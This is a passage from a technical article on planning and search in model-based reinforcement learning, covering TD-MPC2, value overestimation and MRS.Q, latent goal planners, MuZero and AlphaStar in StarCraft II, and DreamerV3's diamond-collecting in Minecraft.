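2. It draws 512 candidate sequences of three actions each. The policy network proposes 24 of them. The rest are random draws around a centre, which starts from the plan left over from the previous decision.
3. The model predicts the rewards along each sequence, and the value function estimates everything that comes after the third step.
4. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences and moves the centre toward them, giving more weight to higher scores. It also narrows or widens the range of the next draws to match how much the best sequences differ.
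5. After six rounds of steps 2 to 4, it picks one of the best sequences, takes its first action and starts again from the next observation.

The score of a sequence is

$$V = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 Q\big(z_3, \pi(z_3)\big)$$

where z₃ is the predicted latent state after three steps and π(z₃) is the action that the policy network would take there.

Suppose the action is a steering angle from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the planner keeps only three sequences. They score 10, 9 and 6, and begin with angles of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. At the usual setting, they get weights of 57%, 35% and 8%, so the next round of draws for the first angle is centred on 0.47, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

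Hansen and his co-authors ran TD-MPC2 with the same settings on 104 tasks, and it outperformed both Dreamer and a standard model-free agent. They say Dreamer performs strongly in games with a fixed list of actions, such as Atari and Minecraft, and that extending TD-MPC2 to such games is an open problem.

For each decision, the planner predicts six rounds of 512 three-step sequences, or about 9,200 steps in total. It still looks only three steps ahead, which would be 0.15 seconds at Minecraft's 20 actions per second.

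### A perfect model with too many plans to try

The usual explanation for such short horizons is compounding error. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes another obstacle, which remains even if the model and the value function are perfect. In its example, the agent walks along a chain of states. One of its A actions moves it forward, and all the others send it to a dead end it can never leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain.

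A planner draws m random sequences of n actions and picks the one with the highest value. Any sequence with a single wrong action ends in the dead end and is worth zero, so only one of the Aⁿ possible sequences has any value. The chance that the planner finds it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 draws, looking further ahead quickly makes the search useless:

| Steps planned ahead | Possible sequences | Chance of drawing the right one |
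|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.00001% |

A better model can't help because this one is already perfect. Repeated rounds of sampling wouldn't help either, because every wrong sequence scores zero and the planner can't identify the ones that came close.

The example is deliberately extreme. The agent could solve the chain by looking one step ahead and trusting its perfect value function. TD-MPC2 also gets some of its candidates from a policy network, so its search is not blind. If that network picked the right action 80% of the time, there would be about a 93% chance that at least one of 24 proposals was a correct ten-step plan. Whether a long search succeeds therefore depends heavily on the policy that guides it, as it did in MuZero.

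### The same search with opposite results

Chang and colleagues tested whether model accuracy determines if search helps by comparing TD-MPC2 with MR.Q. Both agents learn to predict the next latent state and the reward, but MR.Q does so only to get a good representation. Its policy network chooses actions without search. The two agents have similar networks and training losses, so the researchers could add TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2.

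The comparison covered 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and five from Gym, two standard benchmarks for controlling simulated bodies. Search improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of the 12 Control Suite tasks but made MR.Q worse on all 12. It hurt each agent on four of the five Gym tasks.

MR.Q's model had a smaller prediction error over three steps than TD-MPC2's in 13 of the 17 tasks. The table shows the errors for a few of the tasks, in units of 10⁻⁵.

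| Task | MR.Q's model error | Change in MR.Q's score with search | TD-MPC2's model error | Change in TD-MPC2's score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, run | 4.2 | −96 | 9.3 | +67 |
| Walker, run | 3.0 | −263 | 4.4 | +158 |
| Hopper, stand | 2.5 | −28 | 21.2 | +236 |
| Dog, stand | 8.6 | −238 | 4.4 | −349 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 5.4 | −8,395 | 15.9 | +6,502 |
| Ant (Gym) | 4.8 | +166 | 11.5 | −1,901 |

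Chang and colleagues measured the models' accuracy on 50 situations from each trained agent's own play. Search also relies on the model's predictions for actions that the agent would never take, and these may be much worse, as He and colleagues found with MuZero. The comparison still shows that a small error on ordinary play does not guarantee that search will help.

### How search inflates value estimates

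Chang and colleagues trace the damage to overestimation in the value function. Both agents train their value function toward the same kind of target:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

Here a is the action that the agent really took and s′ is the state that followed. The target then asks what would happen if the policy network π chose the next action. When the policy network also plays the game, this causes little trouble, because the agent soon tries the actions that the targets ask about. Adding search breaks the link:

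1. The search chooses the actions, so the stored experience shows the results of the search's choices.
2. The value targets still use the policy network's choices, which are often different.
3. The value function has little or no data on those actions, so it has to guess.
4. Some guesses are too high, and the policy network, which trains to pick actions with high estimated values, drifts toward them.
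5. The inflated guesses enter the targets and spread to earlier states. The search also relies on them when it scores the end of each sequence.

Suppose every steering angle in some state has a true value of 10. The agent has often turned left there, and the value function correctly estimates 10 for left. The agent has never turned right, and the value function wrongly estimates 13 for right. The policy network therefore favours right, and the target for the previous step, if it brings no reward, becomes 0.99 × 13 = 12.9 instead of 9.9. If the policy network chose the actions, the agent would turn right, and training on the result would correct the estimate to 10. But the search chooses the actions, and if its three-step calculation keeps favouring left, the estimate for right stays at 13.

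Measurements at the end of training fit this account. Switching MR.Q to search led to overestimation in nearly every task, and search helped only in Ant, where overestimation was lowest. TD-MPC2 overestimated less, but its estimates were still much too high in the five tasks where it did better without search.

The cleanest solution would be to run a search for every value target, so that the targets match what the agent does. With the usual batch of 256 stored steps, this would add 256 searches to every training update, which Chang and colleagues consider too much computation. Three earlier extensions of TD-MPC2, called TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM, instead train the policy network to stay close to the search's choices. Chang and colleagues found that those choices change much faster during training than the policy network's own, which makes them an unstable target for the network to imitate.

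### The lowest of ten estimates

The paper's solution, MRS.Q, adds TD-MPC2's three-step search to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. Wherever the agent needs the value of a policy action, it takes the lowest of the ten estimates, both in the training targets and at the end of each searched sequence. The ten estimates should roughly agree on familiar actions, so taking the minimum changes little there. They differ more on untested actions. If the estimates for turning right range from 7 to 13, the agent uses 7 and no longer prefers that turn.

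Chang and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with ten random seeds. HumanoidBench, the third set of tasks, uses a humanoid robot with or without hands. In the table, a Gym score of 1 matches the performance of TD3, an established model-free agent, and the other columns give scores divided by 1,000.

| Agent | Search | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
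|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q has the highest score in three of the four columns, but its lead is clear only on HumanoidBench with hands. Its leads over MR.Q on Gym and over TD-MPC2 on HumanoidBench without hands are within the uncertainty of the results. On the Control Suite, MR.Q without search still scores higher. Even the unrepaired search helped MR.Q a little on HumanoidBench with hands, so search does not always hurt it.

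When MRS.Q took the minimum of two value functions instead of ten, it scored 0.63 points lower on Gym and 0.40 lower on HumanoidBench with hands, but only 0.04 lower on the Control Suite. This is better evidence for overestimation than the earlier measurements, because it changes the suspected cause without changing the search. But taking the minimum of ten value functions in TD-MPC2 raised its Gym score by only 0.07, so overestimation can't account for most of its gap to MR.Q there.

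Search is also slow. A million steps of HalfCheetah took 10 hours with MR.Q, 16 hours with MR.Q and ten value functions, and 53 hours with MRS.Q. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the benefit is smaller when rewards are frequent and a fall does not end the episode. They also note that MRS.Q keeps the three-step horizon and that they tested only continuous control tasks, none of which was a video game.

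### Model error has not gone away

In the lay summary of *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang and colleagues call overestimation "the real culprit" behind the weak record of model-based learning. The paper itself is more careful and says model accuracy remains important.

Later work supports the careful version of this claim. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) extends BMPC by training four dynamics networks instead of one and averaging their predictions during planning. It also doubles the horizon to six steps and scores each action sequence by averaging six estimates, each of which stops the rollout at a different depth and uses the value function from there. The agent needed 57% fewer steps of experience than BMPC to reach the same overall score on HumanoidBench and the Control Suite.

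When Evers and colleagues added only the extra dynamics networks to BMPC, average performance over training rose by 10% with two networks, 22% with four and 33% with eight. Averaging out the model's errors should not help this much unless those errors matter. Some of the gain, though, may come from more varied training of the reward and value networks, which learn from the predictions of every dynamics network.

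Evers and colleagues also tested a penalty on sequences whose value estimates disagree, which has the same purpose as the ten-way minimum. The penalty helped only in tasks that can end early, for example when the robot falls, so it is unlikely to address the main obstacle for all of model-based learning.

Search during training can improve value estimates. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used a copy of TD-MPC2 trained without search to estimate the value of a stronger agent's play in the dog-running task. The estimates were nearly the same for every episode and far too low, probably because its training had not included actions that lead to high returns. The random sampling in TD-MPC2's search exposes the agent to more varied actions during training, which can partly correct such errors.

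### Planning toward a picture of the goal

Things other than the value function can also mislead a search. Some recent planners, built mainly for robots, use no rewards or value function. They encode an image of the goal as a latent state and look for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it. Most use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps the best, and samples again around them.

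Scoring plans by how close they get to the goal works poorly when the goal is far away. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners that looked five steps ahead on 16 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. An expert took 16 to 53 steps to complete them. When the planners used the real simulator instead of the learned model and scored plans by true distance to the target, 92% of attempts succeeded with the target five steps away, but only 41% succeeded with it 20 steps away. The learned model managed 40% at 20 steps, so a perfect model would have helped very little. A robot often has to move its gripper away from the target position before it can grasp an object, and a planner that rewards closeness rejects such detours. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not help the planner reach more distant targets, but planning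 all the way to the goal did, and so did adding nearby subgoals from an expert.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) found a similar problem in TwoRoom, where the agent must pass through a door in a dividing wall. The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The model's predictions were still good at 75 steps, three times the planner's horizon. The failures came from scoring plans by the distance between latent states. This distance stopped growing when states were moderately far apart and then shrank, so moving away from a distant goal could improve the score.

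Singh replaced this distance with a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two recorded frames. Without any change to the model, success on the distant goals rose to 98%. The network's estimate was 24% higher for a goal on the other side of the wall than for one equally far away in the same room. With another team's version of the model, whose predictions were less accurate, planning with the network's estimate succeeded only 34% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler score based on the agent's estimated position. These results come from one small environment, with one training run per model.

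Researchers can also change how they train the model. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) taught a model to predict whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. On Wall, another task with a door, success rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. Gains were smaller in TwoRoom, Reacher (a jointed-arm task) and a cube-moving task, and there was no gain in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

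### Search failures and scoring failures

When a planner fails, its search may never have tried a good action sequence, or it may have tried one and scored it too low. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated these cases using short tasks with known solutions. After each failure, they scored the known solution with the planner's own rule. If it scored better than every sequence the search had tried, they attributed the failure to the search, because the planner would have chosen the solution if the search had found it. Otherwise, they attributed it to the scoring.

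| Tasks | Failures | Search at fault | Scoring at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 62 | 52 | 10 |
| Wall | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| Meta-World | 152 | 0 | 152 |
| RoboCasa (a simulated kitchen) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The Push-T and Wall results are a practical version of the chain example. *IMWM* (2026) also reports that a planner can fail even when it uses the real environment as its model, because its limited search never tries a sequence that reaches the goal. Starting the search from recorded demonstrations helped in both studies. In Jia and colleagues' tests, it raised success on Wall from 39 to 59 of 64 tasks, and on Push-T from 62 to 80 of 96 with one of the two models.

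More search is not always necessary, however. Li, Li and colleagues (*How Much Planning Is Enough?*, 2026) cut the number of sequences that five planners tried on Push-T, Cube, Reacher and TwoRoom. Depending on the planner and the task, between 3.3% and 80% of the usual number was enough to keep the success rate about the same.

On Meta-World, the scoring rule worked well when Jia and colleagues applied it to the actual outcomes of plans, ranking a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions, the figure was 54%, close to chance. The prediction errors were larger than the differences between good and bad plans, so the search picked plans whose predicted scores were too high.

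More search makes this worse. If N plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent with a typical size of σ, the best-looking plan is overrated by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

That is 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000. On Meta-World, a search four times larger found plans with better predicted outcomes in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with one model and rose only from 27 to 34 with the other. Averaging the 30 most similar recorded demonstrations, without a model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting a model choose among the same 30 solved at most 87. Averaging solved only 13 without information about where the robot's hand had to end up.

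A planner with a good model can fail because its search misses the solution, but as the model gets worse, more failures occur because the planner relies on wrong predictions. Jia and colleagues kept the Push-T tasks and the search the same but stored the model's numbers at progressively lower precision. At full precision, scoring caused 22% of the failures for one of their two models and 33% for the other, and at the lowest precision it caused all of them. The evidence for search failures comes only from Push-T and Wall, two simple tasks on a flat surface.

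## StarCraft II: search with too many actions and hidden information

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy an opponent who is doing the same mostly out of sight. A planner has to choose among far more actions than it can evaluate. Unlike TD-MPC2's planner, it also has to estimate what an opponent has and predict what they will do.

### What a planner has to choose

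In the interface that DeepMind's researchers used for *AlphaStar Unplugged*, an action has seven parts. The agent picks them one after another, and each choice depends on the earlier ones.

| Part | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Function | the type of action, such as repairing or training a worker |
| Delay | how many game steps pass before the agent looks and acts again |
| Queued | whether the order starts now or waits for earlier orders to finish |
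| Repeat | whether to issue the same order several times |
| Units | which of the player's units carry out the order |
| Target unit | the unit or building that the order applies to |
| Target point | the place on the map that the order applies to |

Selecting units alone can take up to 64 picks. Together, the parts of an action give about 10²⁶ possible actions per step.

An average game lasts 11 minutes, or about 15,000 game steps, and the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. Keeping only the steps at which a player acted made games 12 times shorter, but a search five actions ahead still covers less than three seconds.

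### Professional level without a simulator

AlphaStar does not use planning. Its network keeps a memory of past observations and outputs an action. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it on 971,000 recorded human games, then by having it play other agents.

An agent that trains against copies of itself can keep cycling through the same strategies, because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors. Vinyals and colleagues therefore built a league of twelve learning agents. Three were the main players, one for each of the game's races, and the other nine looked for weaknesses in them or in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of earlier agents, almost 900 in total, stayed in the league as opponents. Each of the twelve trained for 44 days on 32 Google TPU chips.

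During play, AlphaStar responds about 110 milliseconds after a frame, running its policy without search. Vinyals and colleagues write that this approach "sidesteps" search's problems with imperfect models. AlphaStar's success, like OpenAI Five's, therefore does not show how well a planner would have performed.

Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five more help, writing rewards by hand for intermediate achievements and hard-coding some parts of its play.

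### Searching a sample of the actions

The obvious way to search a huge set of actions is to try only a few of them. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, turned this idea into Sampled MuZero. Whenever the search reaches a new state, it draws K actions, normally from the policy network, and ignores the rest. The search then runs as in MuZero, with one correction to the policy prior:

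$$\hat{P}(a) \;\propto\; \frac{\hat{\beta}(a)}{\beta(a)}\, P(a)$$

P is the network's prior, β is the distribution the actions were drawn from, and β̂ is the fraction of the K draws that were action a. If the draws come from the policy, β and P cancel. An action that comes up twice in 20 draws then gets a prior of 10%, whatever probability the network gave it. Without the correction, the network's probabilities would influence the search twice, once in choosing which actions to consider and again in ranking them.

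Hubert and colleagues proved that the sampled result approaches the full one as the number of samples, K, grows, with a typical error that shrinks like 1/√K. In Go, which has 362 possible moves, 50 samples came close to the strength of a search over all of them. In Ms. Pac-Man, three samples were nearly enough, but two were not. Hubert and colleagues ran each of these settings only once.

Sampling works when the policy already gives good actions a reasonable probability. The chance that K draws include an action with probability p is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With 20 draws, the sample includes an action with probability 10% about 88% of the time, but one with probability 0.1% only 2% of the time. Sampled search can therefore choose better among the actions a policy already tends to take, but it will rarely find a plan that relies on actions the policy is very unlikely to take.

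### MuZero learns from human games

*AlphaStar Unplugged* tested this kind of search in StarCraft II. Its agents learned only from recordings of 1.4 million games by players in the top 22%. They all started from *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions.

The MuZero agent added a latent model to a network like AlphaStar's. The policy learned to copy the players, and the value function learned to predict who would win. During play, the search considered 20 sampled actions, and larger samples brought no improvement.

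The search improved only the function (what to do) and the delay (when to do it). The cloned policy chose the rest, including which units to use and where to send them. To save time, the model left those parts out below the first action in the tree, so an imagined future could contain "attack, then build" but not which units attack or where. The search therefore barely tested tactical planning.

The researchers rated each agent with Elo, the system used in chess, fixing the game's "very hard" built-in bot at 1000. The expected score of player A against player B is

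$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

They also measured *robustness*, which is in effect an agent's win rate against the reference opponent that troubles it most. (The printed formula subtracts this rate from one, but the reported scores only make sense as the rate itself.)

| Agent | What it adds to copying players | Elo | Robustness | Wins against the built-in bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | nothing | 1380 | 25% | 88% |
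| MuZero Supervised | value function and latent model, no search | 1425 | 30% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned cloning | extra training on wins by top players | 1485 | 36% | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | model-free reinforcement learning | 1548 | 43% | 98% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | the same, with reweighted updates | 1563 | 43% | 97% |
| MuZero Supervised with search | search during play | 1578 | 50% | 95% |
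| AlphaStar Final | league training | 2968 | 100% | 100% |

Search during play raised the same network's Elo rating from 1425 to 1578, for an expected win rate of about 71% against the version without search. The 50% robustness of the version with search may understate the gain, because the reference opponents include the agent itself, and its expected win rate against its own copy is at most 50%.

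But the best model-free agent came within 15 Elo points, a difference of about 52 wins in 100 games. It needs only its policy during play, while the MuZero agent runs a search for every action. *AlphaStar Unplugged* says the search made the MuZero agent slower but gives no figure. Search also doesn't account for all of MuZero's advantage over plain cloning, since training the value function and the latent model raised Elo by 45 points before any search was used.

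### Search in training makes the policy collapse

In Atari, MuZero Unplugged gained most from search during training, but the same method failed in StarCraft II. The policy soon settled on a few actions whose estimated values were much too high.

To find out why, the researchers tested the search one round at a time. Running it on top of the cloned policy improved play, and they trained a new model to copy the improved choices. They then ran the search on top of the new model, using the old value function. This second search undid some of the gain, playing worse than both the new model alone and the first search. They suspect that it sampled actions that rarely appear in the recordings and overestimated their values, as happens in continuous control. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot correct these estimates by playing.

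Model-free agents had the same problem. An *actor-critic* method trains a policy (the actor) using the judgments of a value function (the critic). The agent's win rate against the built-in bot rose and then fell when the critic kept learning to evaluate the new policy, but stayed high when the researchers froze the critic at its estimate for human play. Q-learning agents won no games against the bot. The collapse is therefore better explained by learning values from a fixed set of recordings than by MuZero's latent model. The best agents in the table all stayed close to human play.

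### Why hidden information breaks a simple tree

MuZero's deterministic model predicts one next state for each action, but in StarCraft II the result can depend on what the opponent has built out of sight. A model for StarCraft II has to predict a distribution over those hidden states, because planning with their average leaves out the value of scouting.

Suppose the opponent is secretly building either aircraft or ground troops, with equal probability. The right counter wins 90% of the time and the wrong one 20%, so choosing blindly wins 55%. Scouting first uses resources and lowers both win rates by five points, but the player then picks the right counter and wins 85%. A deterministic model predicts only one state after scouting. Either counter wins 50% of the time on average from that state, so a search that continues past it estimates a 50% win rate and rejects scouting, as in Jiang's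 two-room example.

Stochastic MuZero's chance points would let the tree branch on what the scout sees. Backgammon has 21 distinct rolls with fixed probabilities, but StarCraft II has an enormous number of possible enemy armies, and their probabilities depend on an opponent who is trying to surprise the player. According to *AlphaStar Unplugged*, most of the uncertainty comes from the opponent, though the game engine adds a little randomness.

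An opponent who adapts can exploit a search that always picks the best reply to the opponent's predicted move, just as a rock, paper, scissors player can beat someone whose moves are predictable. A good plan may therefore have to choose randomly among strategies, and the value of a hidden attack depends on how often the player makes it. Chess avoids this problem because both players see the board and take turns.

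Search can work despite hidden information. Search-based programs have beaten professionals at poker, as Hubert and colleagues mention. But a poker program is given the rules, and an opponent in Texas hold'em can have only 1,326 different pairs of cards. A StarCraft planner has to learn the rules from recordings, and the game has too many possible hidden states to list.

During training, AlphaStar avoided some of this problem by giving its value function the opponent's observations as well as its own. In a separate test, this raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. AlphaStar could do this because it does not use the value function when it plays. A search needs a value function during play, when the opponent's observations are hidden, so it cannot use this method.

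Memory would help a planner keep track of what it has scouted, but it was hard to use. In tests of behaviour cloning, an agent with an LSTM, the type of memory AlphaStar used, beat the built-in bot 70% of the time, compared with 84% for an agent with no memory. A transformer reached 89%, but only with twice as much training. The agents in the main comparison, including MuZero, therefore had no memory. The game's interface gave them the last known state of enemy buildings, but they had no record of an enemy army once it was out of sight.

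### Multi-agent search in small battles

Search has done better in a smaller version of the problem. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of short battles in which each unit is a separate agent that sees only its surroundings. There is no base to build, and the game's own AI controls the enemy. A battle of 27 units against 30 still has about 10⁴² possible joint actions.

*Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAZero for these battles. Its learned model gives every unit its own latent state and uses the same network to update each one. An attention layer passes information between units, since a unit's future depends on what its neighbours do. The model predicts one reward and one value for the whole team. When Liu and colleagues replaced this design with a single undivided model, the agent learned to win only in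 the simplest battle.

MAZero's search samples 10 joint actions per state and runs 100 simulations. Because the learned model is deterministic, revisiting a branch gives no new information about random outcomes, so Liu and colleagues saw no reason to average all the results below an action. MAZero averages only the best quarter of the estimates at each depth and gives deeper ones less weight, since the model's errors grow with depth. Training also pushes the policy harder toward actions with a large estimated advantage.

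This optimism is the opposite of MRS.Q's remedy in continuous control, which is to take the lowest of ten value estimates. Optimism may work for MAZero because the agent keeps playing the real game as it trains, which exposes attacks it has overrated.

Liu and colleagues report results for eight of SMAC's 23 battles. In these, MAZero learned from fewer steps than model-free agents and matched or beat MAMBA, a multi-agent relative of Dreamer. Its advantage was clearest in the battle of two units against 64, where each unit has up to 70 possible actions. With only two units to coordinate, a sample of ten joint actions covers more of the useful choices than it would with a larger team.

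Search mattered mostly during training, as in Hamrick and colleagues' tests. When search was switched off after training and each unit acted on its own view, the agents kept about 90% of their win rate on average, but in one battle it fell from 95% to 62%. *MALinZero* (2025) compares a new search method with MAZero on SMAC and its successor, SMACv2.

These battles test search with many actions fairly well, but they leave out most of the game's hidden information. A few enemy units may be briefly out of sight, but the player never has to guess what the opponent has been building for five minutes, and the built-in AI does not adapt its strategy to the agent's habits.

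### A StarCraft model that predicts its own side well

*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced StarWM, a world model that again includes the economy and the fog of war. StarWM is a language model with 8 billion parameters. It reads a text description of what the player can see and the planned actions, and writes a description of what the player will see five seconds later. It learned from about 50,000 examples, all from games on one map between a scripted agent and the built-in AI, with both playing the same race.

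The simplest baseline predicts that nothing changes. Lower values in the table are better. The position score measures how far predicted units are from the real ones and adds a penalty for missing or invented units.

| What the model predicts | Copying the current view | StarWM |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the player's minerals | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Error in the progress of construction and training | 24.8 points | 0.4 points |
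| Position score, own side | 8.37 | 3.46 |
| Position score, enemy side | 16.13 | 18.09 |

StarWM predicts the player's own side well, since income and building times follow fixed rules. It predicts enemy positions less accurately than a baseline that assumes nothing moves. Adding earlier observations helped slightly, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model needs a better memory and an explicit belief about what it can't see.

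The agent built on StarWM does very little search. A language model proposes an action, StarWM predicts the result, and the language model keeps or revises its proposal. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, this raised wins against three levels of the built-in AI from 13 to 28 out of 60 games.

Some of the improvement came from letting the policy reconsider its decisions. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter policy and 20 games per version, the policy alone won none. Reconsidering without a prediction gave one win, adding predictions from an untrained language model gave two, and using StarWM's predictions gave four. These numbers are too small to separate the versions reliably. The slowdown is clearer, with each decision taking 11.6 seconds instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues paused the game while the agent was choosing an action, whereas AlphaStar observed the game every 0.37 seconds on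 average.

So far in StarCraft II, a good policy has helped far more than predicting a few seconds ahead. The larger StarWM agent won half of its games against the built-in AI's "very hard" level. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, an agent trained by behaviour cloning on human games won 88% against the same level, on ten maps and with all three races.

### Did search fail, or did it lack computing power?

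The MuZero agent with search had an Elo rating of 1578, against 2968 for AlphaStar Final, so it would be expected to win about one game in 3,000 between them. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the two agents differ in many other ways. AlphaStar Final trained against a league of opponents that kept adapting, and it had a separate network for each race. Before league training, a version of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate human games, with the same separate networks and fine-tuning, was rated 1545, slightly below MuZero with search. AlphaStar gained the remaining 1,400 or so points by playing, which the MuZero agent never did during training.

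The MuZero agent also had far less computing power. Each of AlphaStar's twelve learners processed about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days, or roughly 2.3 trillion steps in total. The MuZero agent trained on 10 billion, about 230 times fewer. This comparison excludes the computation used to run AlphaStar's games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* puts the difference in computing power at several orders of magnitude.

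Model-free agents that learned from the same recordings are a fairer comparison, and search offered little benefit over them. It gave the highest rating by a small margin, but it slowed play and could not improve the policy during training. Each setting had only one trained model, so the top three places could easily change in a rerun. These results are good evidence that search adds little when an agent learns from human games and can improve only the type and timing of its actions.

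This is weak evidence about a planner that learns by playing. MuZero's search did well in Atari, and MAZero's in small battles, when real play could expose wrong values. A MuZero trained in AlphaStar's league would have that correction, although its model would still have to deal with hidden armies. None of these studies ran that experiment, and one likely reason is the computation required. AlphaStar's learners used each step twice, so each agent made about 95 billion new decisions. At 50 simulations per decision, each of the league's twelve agents would need nearly 5 trillion simulations, about 19 times what MuZero needed for an Atari game. A laboratory would have to run these on top of the league's own computation, for a game in which model-free learning had already reached Grandmaster level.

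## Minecraft: the Dreamer agents

The MuZero agent in StarCraft II had to search before every action, whereas the Dreamer agents generate imagined trajectories only during training. During play, they only encode the screen and follow their policy, as AlphaStar did. Minecraft is the largest game in which this use of a learned world model has clearly helped.

The usual test is to collect a diamond. Diamonds lie deep underground, and only an iron pickaxe can mine them. To make one, the player needs wood, then stone, then iron ore and a furnace to smelt it.

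### How Dreamer learns

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, and *Nature* published the final version in 2025. DreamerV3 trains a world model, a critic (the value function) and an actor (the policy) together on stored gameplay.

The world model's latent state has two parts. The memory h summarises everything so far, and z describes the current screen:

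$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

At each step, f updates the memory with the last action. The encoder q then turns the real screen x into a description, and p predicts that description from the memory alone. In a rollout there is no real screen, so the model samples a description from the probabilities p predicts. This sampling lets it represent random events, which MuZero's model cannot do. Other parts of the network predict the reward and whether the game continues, and reconstruct the input.

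Training makes p's predictions match q's descriptions. It also makes the descriptions easier to predict, with a tenth of the weight. This second objective could make the descriptions uninformative, so Dreamer also reconstructs the input and ignores any mismatch between predictions and descriptions below about 1.44 bits.

Hafner and colleagues tested which training signal matters most by blocking each in turn from shaping the latent state. Dreamer depended mainly on reconstructing its input, and much less on predicting rewards and values, which are almost all that MuZero's model learns from. This is useful in Minecraft, where an agent may play for minutes without any reward.

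The actor and critic learn from rollouts of about 16 steps that start from stored moments. For each imagined step, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the target as

$$V^\lambda_t = \hat{r}_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\, V^\lambda_{t+1}\right]$$

with λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.997 in Dreamer. The target mixes the critic's estimate for the next state with the target already computed for it, working backwards from the end of the rollout.

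Suppose an imagined player reaches a tree and gets a log, for a reward of 1, on the third step. The critic's estimates after the three steps are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The targets are 1.20 for the third step, 1.18 for the second and 1.14 for the first. If the critic valued the starting point at 0.4, the first action turned out 0.74 better than expected, so training makes the actor more likely to choose it.

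Dreamer divides this difference by the spread of recent returns if that spread is larger than 1. A small bonus for varied actions keeps the actor exploring. The same settings can then work in games scored in single points and in games scored in millions.

### Diamonds from scratch

In the Minecraft test, DreamerV3 earned one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in a game, from a log and a crafting table up to an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also gained 0.01 points for each heart of health it recovered and lost 0.01 points for each heart it lost.

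These intermediate points were essential because Dreamer's discount factor, the same as MuZero's, gives it a horizon of about 333 steps, or only 17 seconds of Minecraft. Chopping a tree therefore gets its value from the log a few seconds away, and almost none from a diamond 20 minutes away. The agent was still not told the recipes or how many of each item it would need.

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 ten times with its default settings, for 100 million steps each. Every run found at least one diamond. The model-free agents PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA got no further than the iron pickaxe, although the team had tuned Rainbow and IMPALA for the task. At the end of training, the average score per game was 9.1 for DreamerV3, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO.

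Every DreamerV3 training run found a diamond, but the agent rarely found one in any given game. At the end of training, it found diamonds in 0.4% of games, or one game in 250. Games lasted up to 30 minutes, so that is up to 125 hours of play per diamond.

Scientific American (2025) reported that Dreamer needs about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond. A full run also took nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once, for a total of about 1,400 hours (58 days) of play.

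Several changes made the game easier:

- Blocks broke faster than in the normal game. A player normally has to hold a button down until the block breaks, which is hard for a policy that samples a new action 20 times a second. If a block took 60 steps and the policy pressed the button 95% of the time, it would hold on long enough in only 5% of attempts. With 5 steps, it would succeed in 77%.
- A single action crafted an item. A human player has to open a menu and drag the ingredients into place with the mouse.
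- The agent received exact counts of everything it carried, as well as a small image of 64 by 64 pixels.
- A jump lasted 200 milliseconds even if the agent pressed the key for only one step.

### VPT: copying a quarter of a million hours of video

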